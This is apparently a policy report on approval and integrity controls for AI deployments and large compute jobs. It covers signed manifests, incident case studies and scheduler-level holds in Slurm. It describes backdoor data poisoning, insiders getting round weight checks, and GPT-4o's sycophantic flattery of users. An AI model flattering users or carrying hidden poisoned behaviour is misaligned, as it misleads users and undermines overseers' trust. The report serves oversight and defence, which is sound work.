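The system refuses the release, leaves the old version running and reports that the prompt differs from the approved one. It does this whether the person who edited the prompt was trying to steal from the shop or answering a reasonable request from the shop's manager. Putting the new hash in the manifest would not help, because changing the manifest would invalidate the colleague's signature. The engineer has to restore the $100 limit or ask for approval of the $1,000 limit.

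If the deployment system had checked only whether Monday's ticket was marked "approved", it would have released the altered prompt.

A file could change after the deployment system has examined it, so each server should hash the copy it loads each time it starts. Regular checks on every server would catch later changes, as well as any server that the installers had missed, as happened at Knight. Google's daily check only alerts the owners, but an AI company could automatically stop sending users to a server that failed the check.

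### What matching files cannot reveal

A matching hash shows that the company is using the weights somebody approved, but not that those weights are safe. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour, and argues that it is harder to protect in AI than in ordinary software. A reviewer can read a conventional program's instructions, but a model learns its behaviour from enormous quantities of data, so an attacker who adds harmful examples to the data may leave no obvious trace in the model. The paper cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

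An approver could sign the manifest for such a model in good faith, and every later check would succeed. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend combining secure infrastructure with audits of the training data, tests of the finished model and monitoring of the model in use. They consider all four underdeveloped. They also propose auditable records of which data a company used and where it came from, which would extend provenance from the weights back to the training run. If investigators later found a harmful document, they could at least identify the models trained on it.

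Hashes can still help explain why a model's behaviour has changed. In April 2025, tests showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might have fine-tuned the model or controlled it in some other way, but outsiders had no way to find out. If each release had a signed manifest, the company's own staff could see whether the weights or settings had changed and who had approved the change.

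Checks on stored files also do not prove which model produced a particular answer. Someone who controlled a server might load the approved weights, pass the check and then answer users with a different model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had called the project "provable inference", but now prefers "inference verification" because there are several ways to gain high assurance.

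Anthropic does not explain how the prototype works or what share of outputs it checks. One possible method is to rerun a random sample of inputs through the approved weights on a separate machine and compare the results with the original answers. Small differences in how chips perform arithmetic can make the outputs differ even when the weights are identical. The comparison therefore has to allow some variation, but not so much that a slightly altered model would pass.

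While developing the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a signature lets the receiving program detect whether they were altered on the way. The signing has already caught one problem, which Anthropic describes as an extremely rare and benign glitch. This suggests that the check can detect real faults in a working system, but one accident is little evidence of how well it would work against a skilled insider.

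A company has to verify the prompt that the model received as well as the weights behind its answer. Verifying the weights alone would not have exposed the Grok prompt changes of February and May 2025, because the approved weights could have produced every answer given under the changed prompts.

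## What counts as a production change to a deployed model

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have explained at least nine changes between April 2025 and April 2026 that made their deployed models behave worse. OpenAI traced one of them to new training. The other eight involved instructions, settings or software around the model, so a rule requiring approval only for new weights would not have covered them.

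A production change is any change that can alter what a deployed model does for its users, inside or outside the company. This includes changes with unexpected effects, because engineers often don't expect a change to affect the model's answers. A company can work out what the definition covers by following one message from the user to the model and back, listing everything that could affect the reply.

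| Layer | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Train the model further on users' ratings |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Add a limit on the length of answers |
| Safety classifiers | Score messages for danger and block those above a cut-off | Raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Routing | Chooses the model or server that handles a request | Send short questions to a cheaper model |
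| Sampling settings | Control how the model picks each token from the likely candidates | Make the choice more random |
| Numerical precision and serving code | Determine how the chips do the model's arithmetic | Store numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 |
| Tools and permissions | Let the model act outside the conversation | Allow it to send email without asking |
| Retrieval sources | Supply documents or web pages for the model to read | Add posts from a social network |
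| Memory | Keeps material from earlier in a conversation or from past ones | Delete older notes to save money |
| Feature flags | Switch functions on or off without a new release | Turn on web search for one group |
| Share of users exposed | Sets how many people get a version | Go from 1% of users to 50% |

Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity is similarly broad, covering the training data and the infrastructure for training and inference as well as the weights.

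Some of these changes are one-line edits. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million messages a day, and 0.1% of them score between 0.5 and 0.9 on a classifier for weapons questions. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would let another 10,000 messages a day reach the model without changing its weights or prompt.

### New weights in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

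OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores used to favour some answers over others. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

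By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

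A second approver might not have stopped this update, because the people who made the decision already knew about the testers' doubts. An approver would have needed the authority to refuse the update because of those doubts. The approval would also have had to cover the finished update, since approving each component separately would have missed the effect of combining them.

### Routing, sampling and serving code in Claude

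In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made Anthropic's Claude models worse for some users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes all three as infrastructure bugs.

The first bug was in routing. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

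About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so if someone's first message was misrouted, the next probably would be too. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished installing the fix everywhere two weeks later.

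The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The fault affected two Opus models from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third involved sampling and numerical precision. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling software then picks from the most likely ones. Claude's probabilities were calculated using 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into chip instructions, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. The most probable token could differ between the two sets of calculations, and sometimes it was dropped from consideration.

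Anthropic's engineers installed a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. Without the workaround, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), until September 12.

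Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. InfoQ quotes a comment by Mike Hearn criticising the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code).

When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match users' reports to recent changes. A single record of every production change, with its time and the servers it reached, would have shortened the search. This is a good reason to record even changes that need no approval.

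### Defaults, memory and prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar experience in the spring of 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it traced a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. It had misjudged what they wanted, though it had made no technical error.

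On March 26, engineers changed how Claude Code retains its reasoning. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete older reasoning once to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

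The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews and three kinds of automated testing, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking. When Anthropic later had its model Opus 4.7 review the same code, with enough of the surrounding code, it found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

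The third change was to the system prompt. On April 16, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The drop was small, but together the three changes mattered to customers. Fortune (2026) reported that some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that an executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

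Anthropic now runs a wide set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It also promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will add gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a new version runs for a while before it is released more widely.

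These measures are more likely than another approver to catch honest mistakes, since the memory bug passed so many reviews. In such cases, multi-party approval serves only to ensure that at least two people knew about the change and that neither could skip the tests alone.

### Upstream code and web searches in Grok

xAI's July 2025 update added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt from code that most people would not think of as part of the model. They included instructions to reply "just like a human" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok's replies echoed the extremism, and it produced some antisemitic remarks even when users had not written such posts.

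Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and removed instructions one at a time to find the harmful ones, according to the xAI statement that Engadget quotes. xAI temporarily disabled the account to fix the problem. The statement does not identify any check that the update passed or skipped. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, members of Congress asked xAI about its review process, including what safeguards it had added after its unauthorised prompt change in May and whether it had followed a different process for the July release.

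A week later, xAI described a problem with a newer model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a viral joke about the earlier incident and called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said on the subject. xAI adjusted the prompts in response.

The model gave the surname answer because the web had changed. A company can't require approval for changes to the web, but it can require approval for connecting a model to web search, for the list of sites the model may read, and for the instructions on how to use what it finds. The company also needs to repeat its tests after approval, because the same model with the same settings may answer differently a month later.

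### Limited trials and new variants

Companies often test a change on a small percentage of users first, which is sensible. The definition still covers these trials because the people in them are users, and a trial can include many people. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was 5 million.

A disputed trial in India shows why the rule should explicitly cover trials. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft lacked the board's approval. The *New York Times* published his account in 2024, and the NZ Herald reprinted it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*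 noted that Microsoft initially denied the account.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

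If a board reviews models only before "public release", people can argue that a quiet test in one country does not count. A clearer rule would require approval before anyone outside the development team uses the model. The approval could then state who may take part in a trial, the number of participants and the end date, and could even name individual customers. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in June 2026 that the US government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" during its preview.

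The same lawsuit raised the question of whether a variant of an approved model needs its own review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She also testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4.

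A variant with different weights can behave differently, so releasing it is a production change. The person who wants to release it should not decide whether the review applies. Software can make most of these decisions by checking which files and settings have changed, and it should require approval for any change it does not recognise.

### Staff use, rollbacks, automatic updates and customers' models

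A model that only employees use is deployed too. Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public version, and that companies may use it to automate their own research. Its mistakes could therefore end up in later models. They recommend that an internal team and an internal board oversee such deployments. OpenAI employees warned in emails that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

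A model's developers still need to be able to experiment, so the company could let them try new versions among themselves without approval. It could require approval before they open a version to other staff or connect it to tools that can alter the company's code.

A rollback also changes what users get. If a lone engineer may restore the last approved version, the system should restore the whole set of weights, prompts, settings and code. Restoring only part of it can create a combination that nobody has tested, as happened when Knight Capital's staff removed only the new code. Restoring an earlier version than that needs another person's agreement, because the company may have withdrawn it because of a security flaw, for example.

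Automatic updates can unintentionally bypass review. For example, if servers install the newest compiler every night, the arithmetic behind a model's answers could change. The company can prevent this by fixing the compiler's version in the approved settings, so that a new version must be tested and approved before it is installed. Load-balancing software may move traffic every few seconds, too often for someone to approve each move. The approver should instead agree to limits in advance, such as allowing requests to move only between servers with identical settings. If the software had enforced such a limit in 2025, Claude's requests would not have gone to the wrong servers.

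Customers who fine-tune a company's model create new weights too, perhaps thousands of times a day. Having an employee approve each set would be impractical, and the employee would know little about the customer's purpose. The company can instead approve the fine-tuning service, including the models it offers, the safety classifiers that stay on and the automatic tests that each result must pass. Employees should have to review any model that fails a test, and any customer's model before the company offers it to anyone else.

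### How laws define a modification

Laws use narrower definitions because those definitions determine when a company has a duty to a regulator or the public. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Many general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so giving one a harmful new prompt might not meet this definition.

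Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider of a general-purpose model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but it bears little relation to changes in behaviour. Editing a prompt takes no training compute, and most fine-tuning takes far less than a third of the original amount.

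California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, so developers have to judge whether an update like GPT-4o's qualifies. SB 53 also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a release to staff alone does not require this report. Stix and colleagues looked at over 20 earlier laws and proposals and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use.

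The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s rules for medical devices are a more useful model for internal rules. The maker of a device normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For devices that use AI, the maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might allow a program that reads X-rays to learn from new hospitals' images, as long as it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of tests.

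An AI company could approve the plan for a routine change once, rather than approving each step. An approver might agree that a new prompt can go from 1% of users to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, with a day between steps and an automatic halt if complaints double. Skipping a step would require a new request. The approver has to set the limits carefully, because a plan that permits "minor improvements to the prompt" would permit almost any change to it.

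### Four levels of approval

A company can define production changes broadly without requiring a meeting for every edit, which would slow work considerably. It can match the number of approvers to how much a change could affect the model's behaviour, how many people it would reach and how hard it would be to undo. A release that combines several changes should get the strictest treatment that any of them requires, and splitting a release into parts should not lower the requirement.

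The table shows one way to divide the changes.

| Level | Changes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Restoring the last approved version; moving traffic between identical servers; the next step of an approved rollout; a customer's fine-tune that passes the approved tests | The system checks that the change is within the limits and records it |
| One approver | Edits to a prompt; new default settings; changes to sampling, memory or serving code; an updated compiler; new retrieval sources | Tests use the exact version that users will get |
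| Two approvers | New weights for an existing model; routing to a different model; looser safety classifiers; tools that can spend money or alter files; returning to an older version | One approver is outside the team and can refuse because of testers' doubts, even if the scores are good |
| Committee | First use of a more capable model outside its development team, including by staff or in a small trial; removal of a major safeguard; changes to these levels | The committee records its reasons before access begins and sets limits on who may use the model |

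## What an approval for a large compute job covers

The approver of a training run has to decide before the model exists, so the decision depends largely on what the request contains.

Suppose a team wants to continue training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens of medical text. It asks for 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 hours. Its request might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What the approver looks for |
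|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve answers to doctors' questions, as measured by a named test | A possible benefit that justifies this much compute |
| Code version | Hash of the training program and its settings | Evidence that someone other than the author reviewed the code |
| Data | Hashes of four datasets | A known source and a responsible person for each dataset |
| Starting weights | Hash of the existing model | Permission for this team to train that model |
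| Chip count | 1,024 | A number that fits the purpose |
| Duration | Up to 72 hours, starting within seven days | A limit that fits the purpose |
| Outputs | One restricted folder | No copies of the weights anywhere else |
| Users of the result | Six named researchers, for testing only | No deployment without a separate approval |

The outputs include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training so that the run can resume after a failure. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-chip cluster in Japan designed for training runs that save several terabytes of checkpoints every hour. At that rate, a 72-hour run could leave 72 copies of a partly trained model. The restrictions on the final weights should apply to all of them.

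*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similar list for a log of all the computing an AI company does, so that auditors can check how much of it goes into making AI more capable. The log would also record which AI agent, if any, started a research job, and which other jobs and agents that job started. A request should include this too, because an approved job might otherwise start others that nobody has approved.

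### Checking the size against the purpose

An approver can estimate how much computing a job will do with a short formula:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that rate the job achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The medical run would use 1,024 × 72 = 73,728 GPU-hours. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the job achieves 40% utilisation, the total is:

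1,024 × 259,200 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ operations

The approver can compare this with what the task needs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For 70 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens, that also comes to 1.05 × 10²³ operations, so the request is about the right size. If the team had asked for 4,096 chips for the same 72 hours, three quarters of the computing would be unexplained.

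The formula has to use the same peak rate that utilisation was measured against. Konishi and colleagues report utilisation of 36% to 41% in three test runs, measured against a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, the H100's rate for 8-bit numbers. Their 256-chip run achieved 757 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, the medical run would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, nearly twice the first estimate. A company should fix the values used in the formula so that requesters cannot choose their own.

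### What the approver cannot see

Nobody can read 250 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, it would take one person about 1,400 years without a break.

Sampling doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents can plant a hidden behaviour in models smaller than this one. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the medical data contains 250 million documents. If 250 malicious documents were also enough here, an approver who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of them. The approver can require that the datasets have a recorded origin and that someone other than the requester assembled them. These conditions make it harder for one person to hide an unwanted objective in the data, but they do not show that the data is clean.

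A job's stated purpose is also hard to verify. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which work makes AI more capable, and concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless. An approver could similarly treat a job with an unclear purpose as the most sensitive kind of work it might be.

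The scheduler's records will not show whether a job did what was approved. *OmniPilot* (2026) drew on the records of 500,000 jobs, which showed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model it ran. Only 903 jobs could be identified as using software like vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To compare a job with its approval, a company therefore has to collect the details in the request and check the hashes when the job starts.

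### Where to set the threshold

A company can measure a job by the number of chips it uses at once, its GPU-hours, its total operations or its cost. The table compares four jobs, assuming the same peak rate and utilisation as before and a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Job | Chips at once | GPU-hours | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training run, 72 hours | 1,024 | 73,728 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $221,000 |
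| Test of new software, 3 hours | 4,096 | 12,288 | 1.75 × 10²² | $37,000 |
| Slow training run, 60 days | 64 | 92,160 | 1.31 × 10²³ | $276,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 28 minutes | 8 | 3.8 | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | $11 |

A threshold of 1,000 chips would catch the software test, which could displace a lot of other people's work, but would miss the 60-day run. A threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours would do the opposite. Operations are a fairer measure when a cluster has several kinds of chip, since newer chips do more work per hour. Dean and Larsen suggest converting everything to a common unit such as "H100-equivalents", which achieves much the same thing. Cost is easy for managers to understand, but a discount from a cloud provider could move the same job below the threshold.

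The scheduler can read a job's chip count and time limit before the job starts, so the simplest rule is to require approval if either the chip count or the GPU-hours exceeds a threshold.

None of these measures would catch the fine-tuning job. Its running time comes from a test in which Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model in 28 minutes on eight chips. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. Their task was a harmless benchmark, but a job that weakened a model's safeguards could be just as small.

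A company therefore needs a second rule that applies regardless of the job's size. It might require approval for any job that trains the company's most capable models or is meant to produce a model without the usual safeguards. Safety researchers sometimes need such a model to find out what it could do if misused, so the approver should expect some of these requests and focus on where the weights will go. As far as possible, the rule should depend on which weights the job opens, which software can check, rather than on the requester's description of the job.

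### How many jobs a threshold would catch

Konishi and colleagues published the best recent evidence on this question. In early 2025, one project used their whole cluster to adapt two language models to Japanese medicine. Each of the cluster's machines, called nodes, had eight chips. The first three columns below come from their figures. The last column applies the same shares to a busier cluster described in *BootSeer* (2025), where staff submitted over 28,000 jobs in one week.

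| Approval required above | Share of jobs caught | Share of GPU time caught | Reviews per week at 28,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 23.1% | 98.2% | 6,500 |
| 32 chips | 13.6% | 95.4% | 3,800 |
| 128 chips | 3.3% | 73.3% | 900 |

A few large jobs used most of the computing, so a company can review most of its GPU time without reviewing most of its jobs. Konishi and colleagues cite earlier studies of large clusters that found the same pattern. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that 95% of jobs on another cluster requested a single chip, while larger jobs took a disproportionate share of the computing time.

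The exact percentages will transfer less well. A 128-chip job takes up about a sixth of an 800-chip cluster, but a leading AI company might consider it a small experiment and set its threshold much higher. The estimate of 900 reviews a week is also probably too high, since one approval can cover several attempts at the same job. On the Japanese cluster, 16.9% of jobs failed but used only 0.3% of the GPU time, so most of them probably failed soon after starting.

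A 128-chip threshold would have left about 27% of the GPU time unreviewed. One person could use much of that time through smaller jobs, so the threshold also needs a rule that counts each person's jobs together. The project also moved from large jobs to medium-sized ones, of 24 to 128 chips, as it progressed from general medical training to fine-tuning for particular tasks. The threshold would have covered the early work but missed much of the later work, which can affect a model's behavior just as much.

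### When inference becomes training

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify under a policy that requires approval for training but exempts inference because inference leaves the weights unchanged. In this kind of training, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can run on different chips from the ones that adjust the weights. Counting only the chips that adjust the weights could greatly underestimate the size of the run, so the request should list both groups of chips and give their combined total.

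Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without another round of pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers often track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). A company that reviewed only pretraining runs would have had little warning of that improvement.

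The output of an ordinary inference job can later be used for training. Suppose an approver agrees to a batch job in which a model answers 10 million questions so that researchers can study its mistakes. A month later, someone decides to train a new model on the answers. Dean and Larsen's log records whether the text from an inference job feeds into training, and a request form should include a question about this. If the requester says no, training on the answers should need a new approval.

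Some inference jobs deserve review even if nobody will train on the results, because, as Forethought warns, a few executives could gain power from them. A request for a large inference job should specify the task, the tools the model can use and who will receive its output.

The approver also needs to know whether the job will serve one person or many. A company might approve 5,000 chips for an internal chatbot, expecting thousands of employees to share them, and then find that one employee's program is using most of the capacity. To prevent this, the approval can set a maximum for each user. The chatbot's own software would have to enforce it, because the scheduler tracks only the job as a whole.

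### Why a fixed threshold weakens

As algorithms and training data improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and assumed that the score depends on training compute as follows:

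C = k × log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the algorithms and data are. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

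At that rate, a team that needed 73,728 GPU-hours to reach a given level of capability would need 12,288 a year later and 2,048 the year after, even without faster chips. Only the first run would exceed a threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, and it depends heavily on k, which differed among the three families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws on a wider range of evidence and reaches a similar conclusion, that the annual decline is severalfold and possibly tenfold or more.

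Legal thresholds already have this problem. Anthropic described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53. At the rate assumed for the medical run, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach that number. But Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that set performance records. Their compute totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that regulators should also look at what models can do, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

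A company can lower its own threshold much more easily than a legislature can, and it should reconsider the number at least once a year. But each reduction adds reviews. On the Japanese cluster, lowering the threshold from 128 chips to 32 would have quadrupled them. The rule based on which weights a job opens doesn't need this adjustment, because a job that uses a more efficient algorithm still has to open the weights. But that rule doesn't cover new models trained from scratch, so the company still needs a size threshold for those runs.

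### When an approval ends

The approval for the medical run covers 1,024 chips for up to 72 hours, starting within seven days. If the team doesn't start the run in that time, the approval expires and the team has to ask again, since its plans or the available data may have changed.

Many jobs will finish before their approved time runs out. On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of the GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a generous maximum length and end the run once the model stops improving. Approvers should therefore expect requests for more time than a job will need. If the medical team stops after 50 hours, its approval for the other 22 should lapse, because nobody has reviewed any other use for them.

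Asking a person to approve every restart after a fault would be impractical on a large cluster. Konishi and colleagues recorded 21 faults in three months on their 800 chips, and if faults increase in proportion to chips, a cluster of 16,000 would have almost five a day. The software can restart the job under the original approval if the code, data and settings have the same hashes, the job resumes from its own latest checkpoint, and the hours already used still count towards the limit.

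Researchers may also want to change settings during a run, for example by reducing the size of each adjustment to the weights when training becomes unstable. The approver can agree to a range for such settings in advance. A change outside the range needs a new approval, as does any change to the datasets, the starting weights, where the outputs go or who may use them.

The approver should also review very long runs while they are under way. On the Japanese cluster, 13.6% of jobs using 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week. A company could require the approver to check a run's test results every seven days and decide whether it may continue.

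If the medical team needs another 24 hours, it should ask before the first 72 run out. The approver should then consider the new total of 98,304 GPU-hours, not only the extra 24,576. Otherwise, a team could turn a modest run into a very large one through a series of extensions that each looked small. If the approver doesn't answer in time, the job should save a checkpoint and stop, so the team loses some time but not its work.

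## Holding unapproved jobs at the cluster scheduler

The scheduler has to check that the medical run has been approved before starting it, because requiring approval gives no protection if the cluster will start the job without it.

Many clusters schedule jobs with Slurm or Kubernetes, which are both open source. Slurm was built for research computing. Kubernetes runs software of all kinds, and an add-on called Kueue gives it queues and quotas for large jobs. Neither system requires a second person to approve a large job by default, but a company can add that rule to either.

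### From submission to the first calculation

The medical run needs 1,024 chips, or 128 machines with eight chips each. Software could stop it at five points before it calculates anything.

| Point | What happens there | How software can stop the job |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's command | A program reads the request and sends it to the cluster | Refuse to send an incomplete request |
| Controller | The cluster's central program receives the request | Reject the job |
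| Queue | The job waits for free chips | Keep it waiting until someone approves |
| Machines | Each machine receives an order to start its part | Refuse an order that the controller did not sign |
| Weights and data | The job opens the files it needs | Withhold the keys that decrypt them |

The first check is useful mainly as an early warning. *cli_filter Plugin API*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, describes a filter that runs inside three Slurm commands before they contact the controller. The filter could immediately tell the medical team that a job of this size needs approval. But requests can also reach the controller through Slurm's web interface, so the AI company still needs a check in the controller itself.

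The check on each machine backs up the controller. According to an older programmer's guide for Slurm, the controller signs a credential for the work it has authorised, and the software on each machine must verify the signature. A machine can therefore reject an order that did not come from the controller.

### Checks and holds in Slurm

SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* describes a program that a cluster's operators can write and add to the controller. The controller runs it on every submission, whichever command the user chose, and the program can reject the job with an explanation. SchedMD's example rejects jobs that do not state how many machines they need. An AI company could reject any job above its approval threshold that lacks a valid approval. The controller also runs the program when someone modifies a job, so the same check can cover a request to extend an approved job.

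The program has to be fast, because the controller can do little else while it runs. It should not wait for a reply from a person or a distant server, or hash large files. One machine would take several minutes to hash the medical run's data, which is about a terabyte. The company should calculate the hashes beforehand and keep the data where nobody can alter it, so that the program only compares short strings.

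This program is most often a script. If someone breaks or deletes the script while Slurm is running, the controller keeps using the last version that worked. If the script is invalid when the controller starts, the controller does not run. Someone is therefore unlikely to switch the check off by accident.

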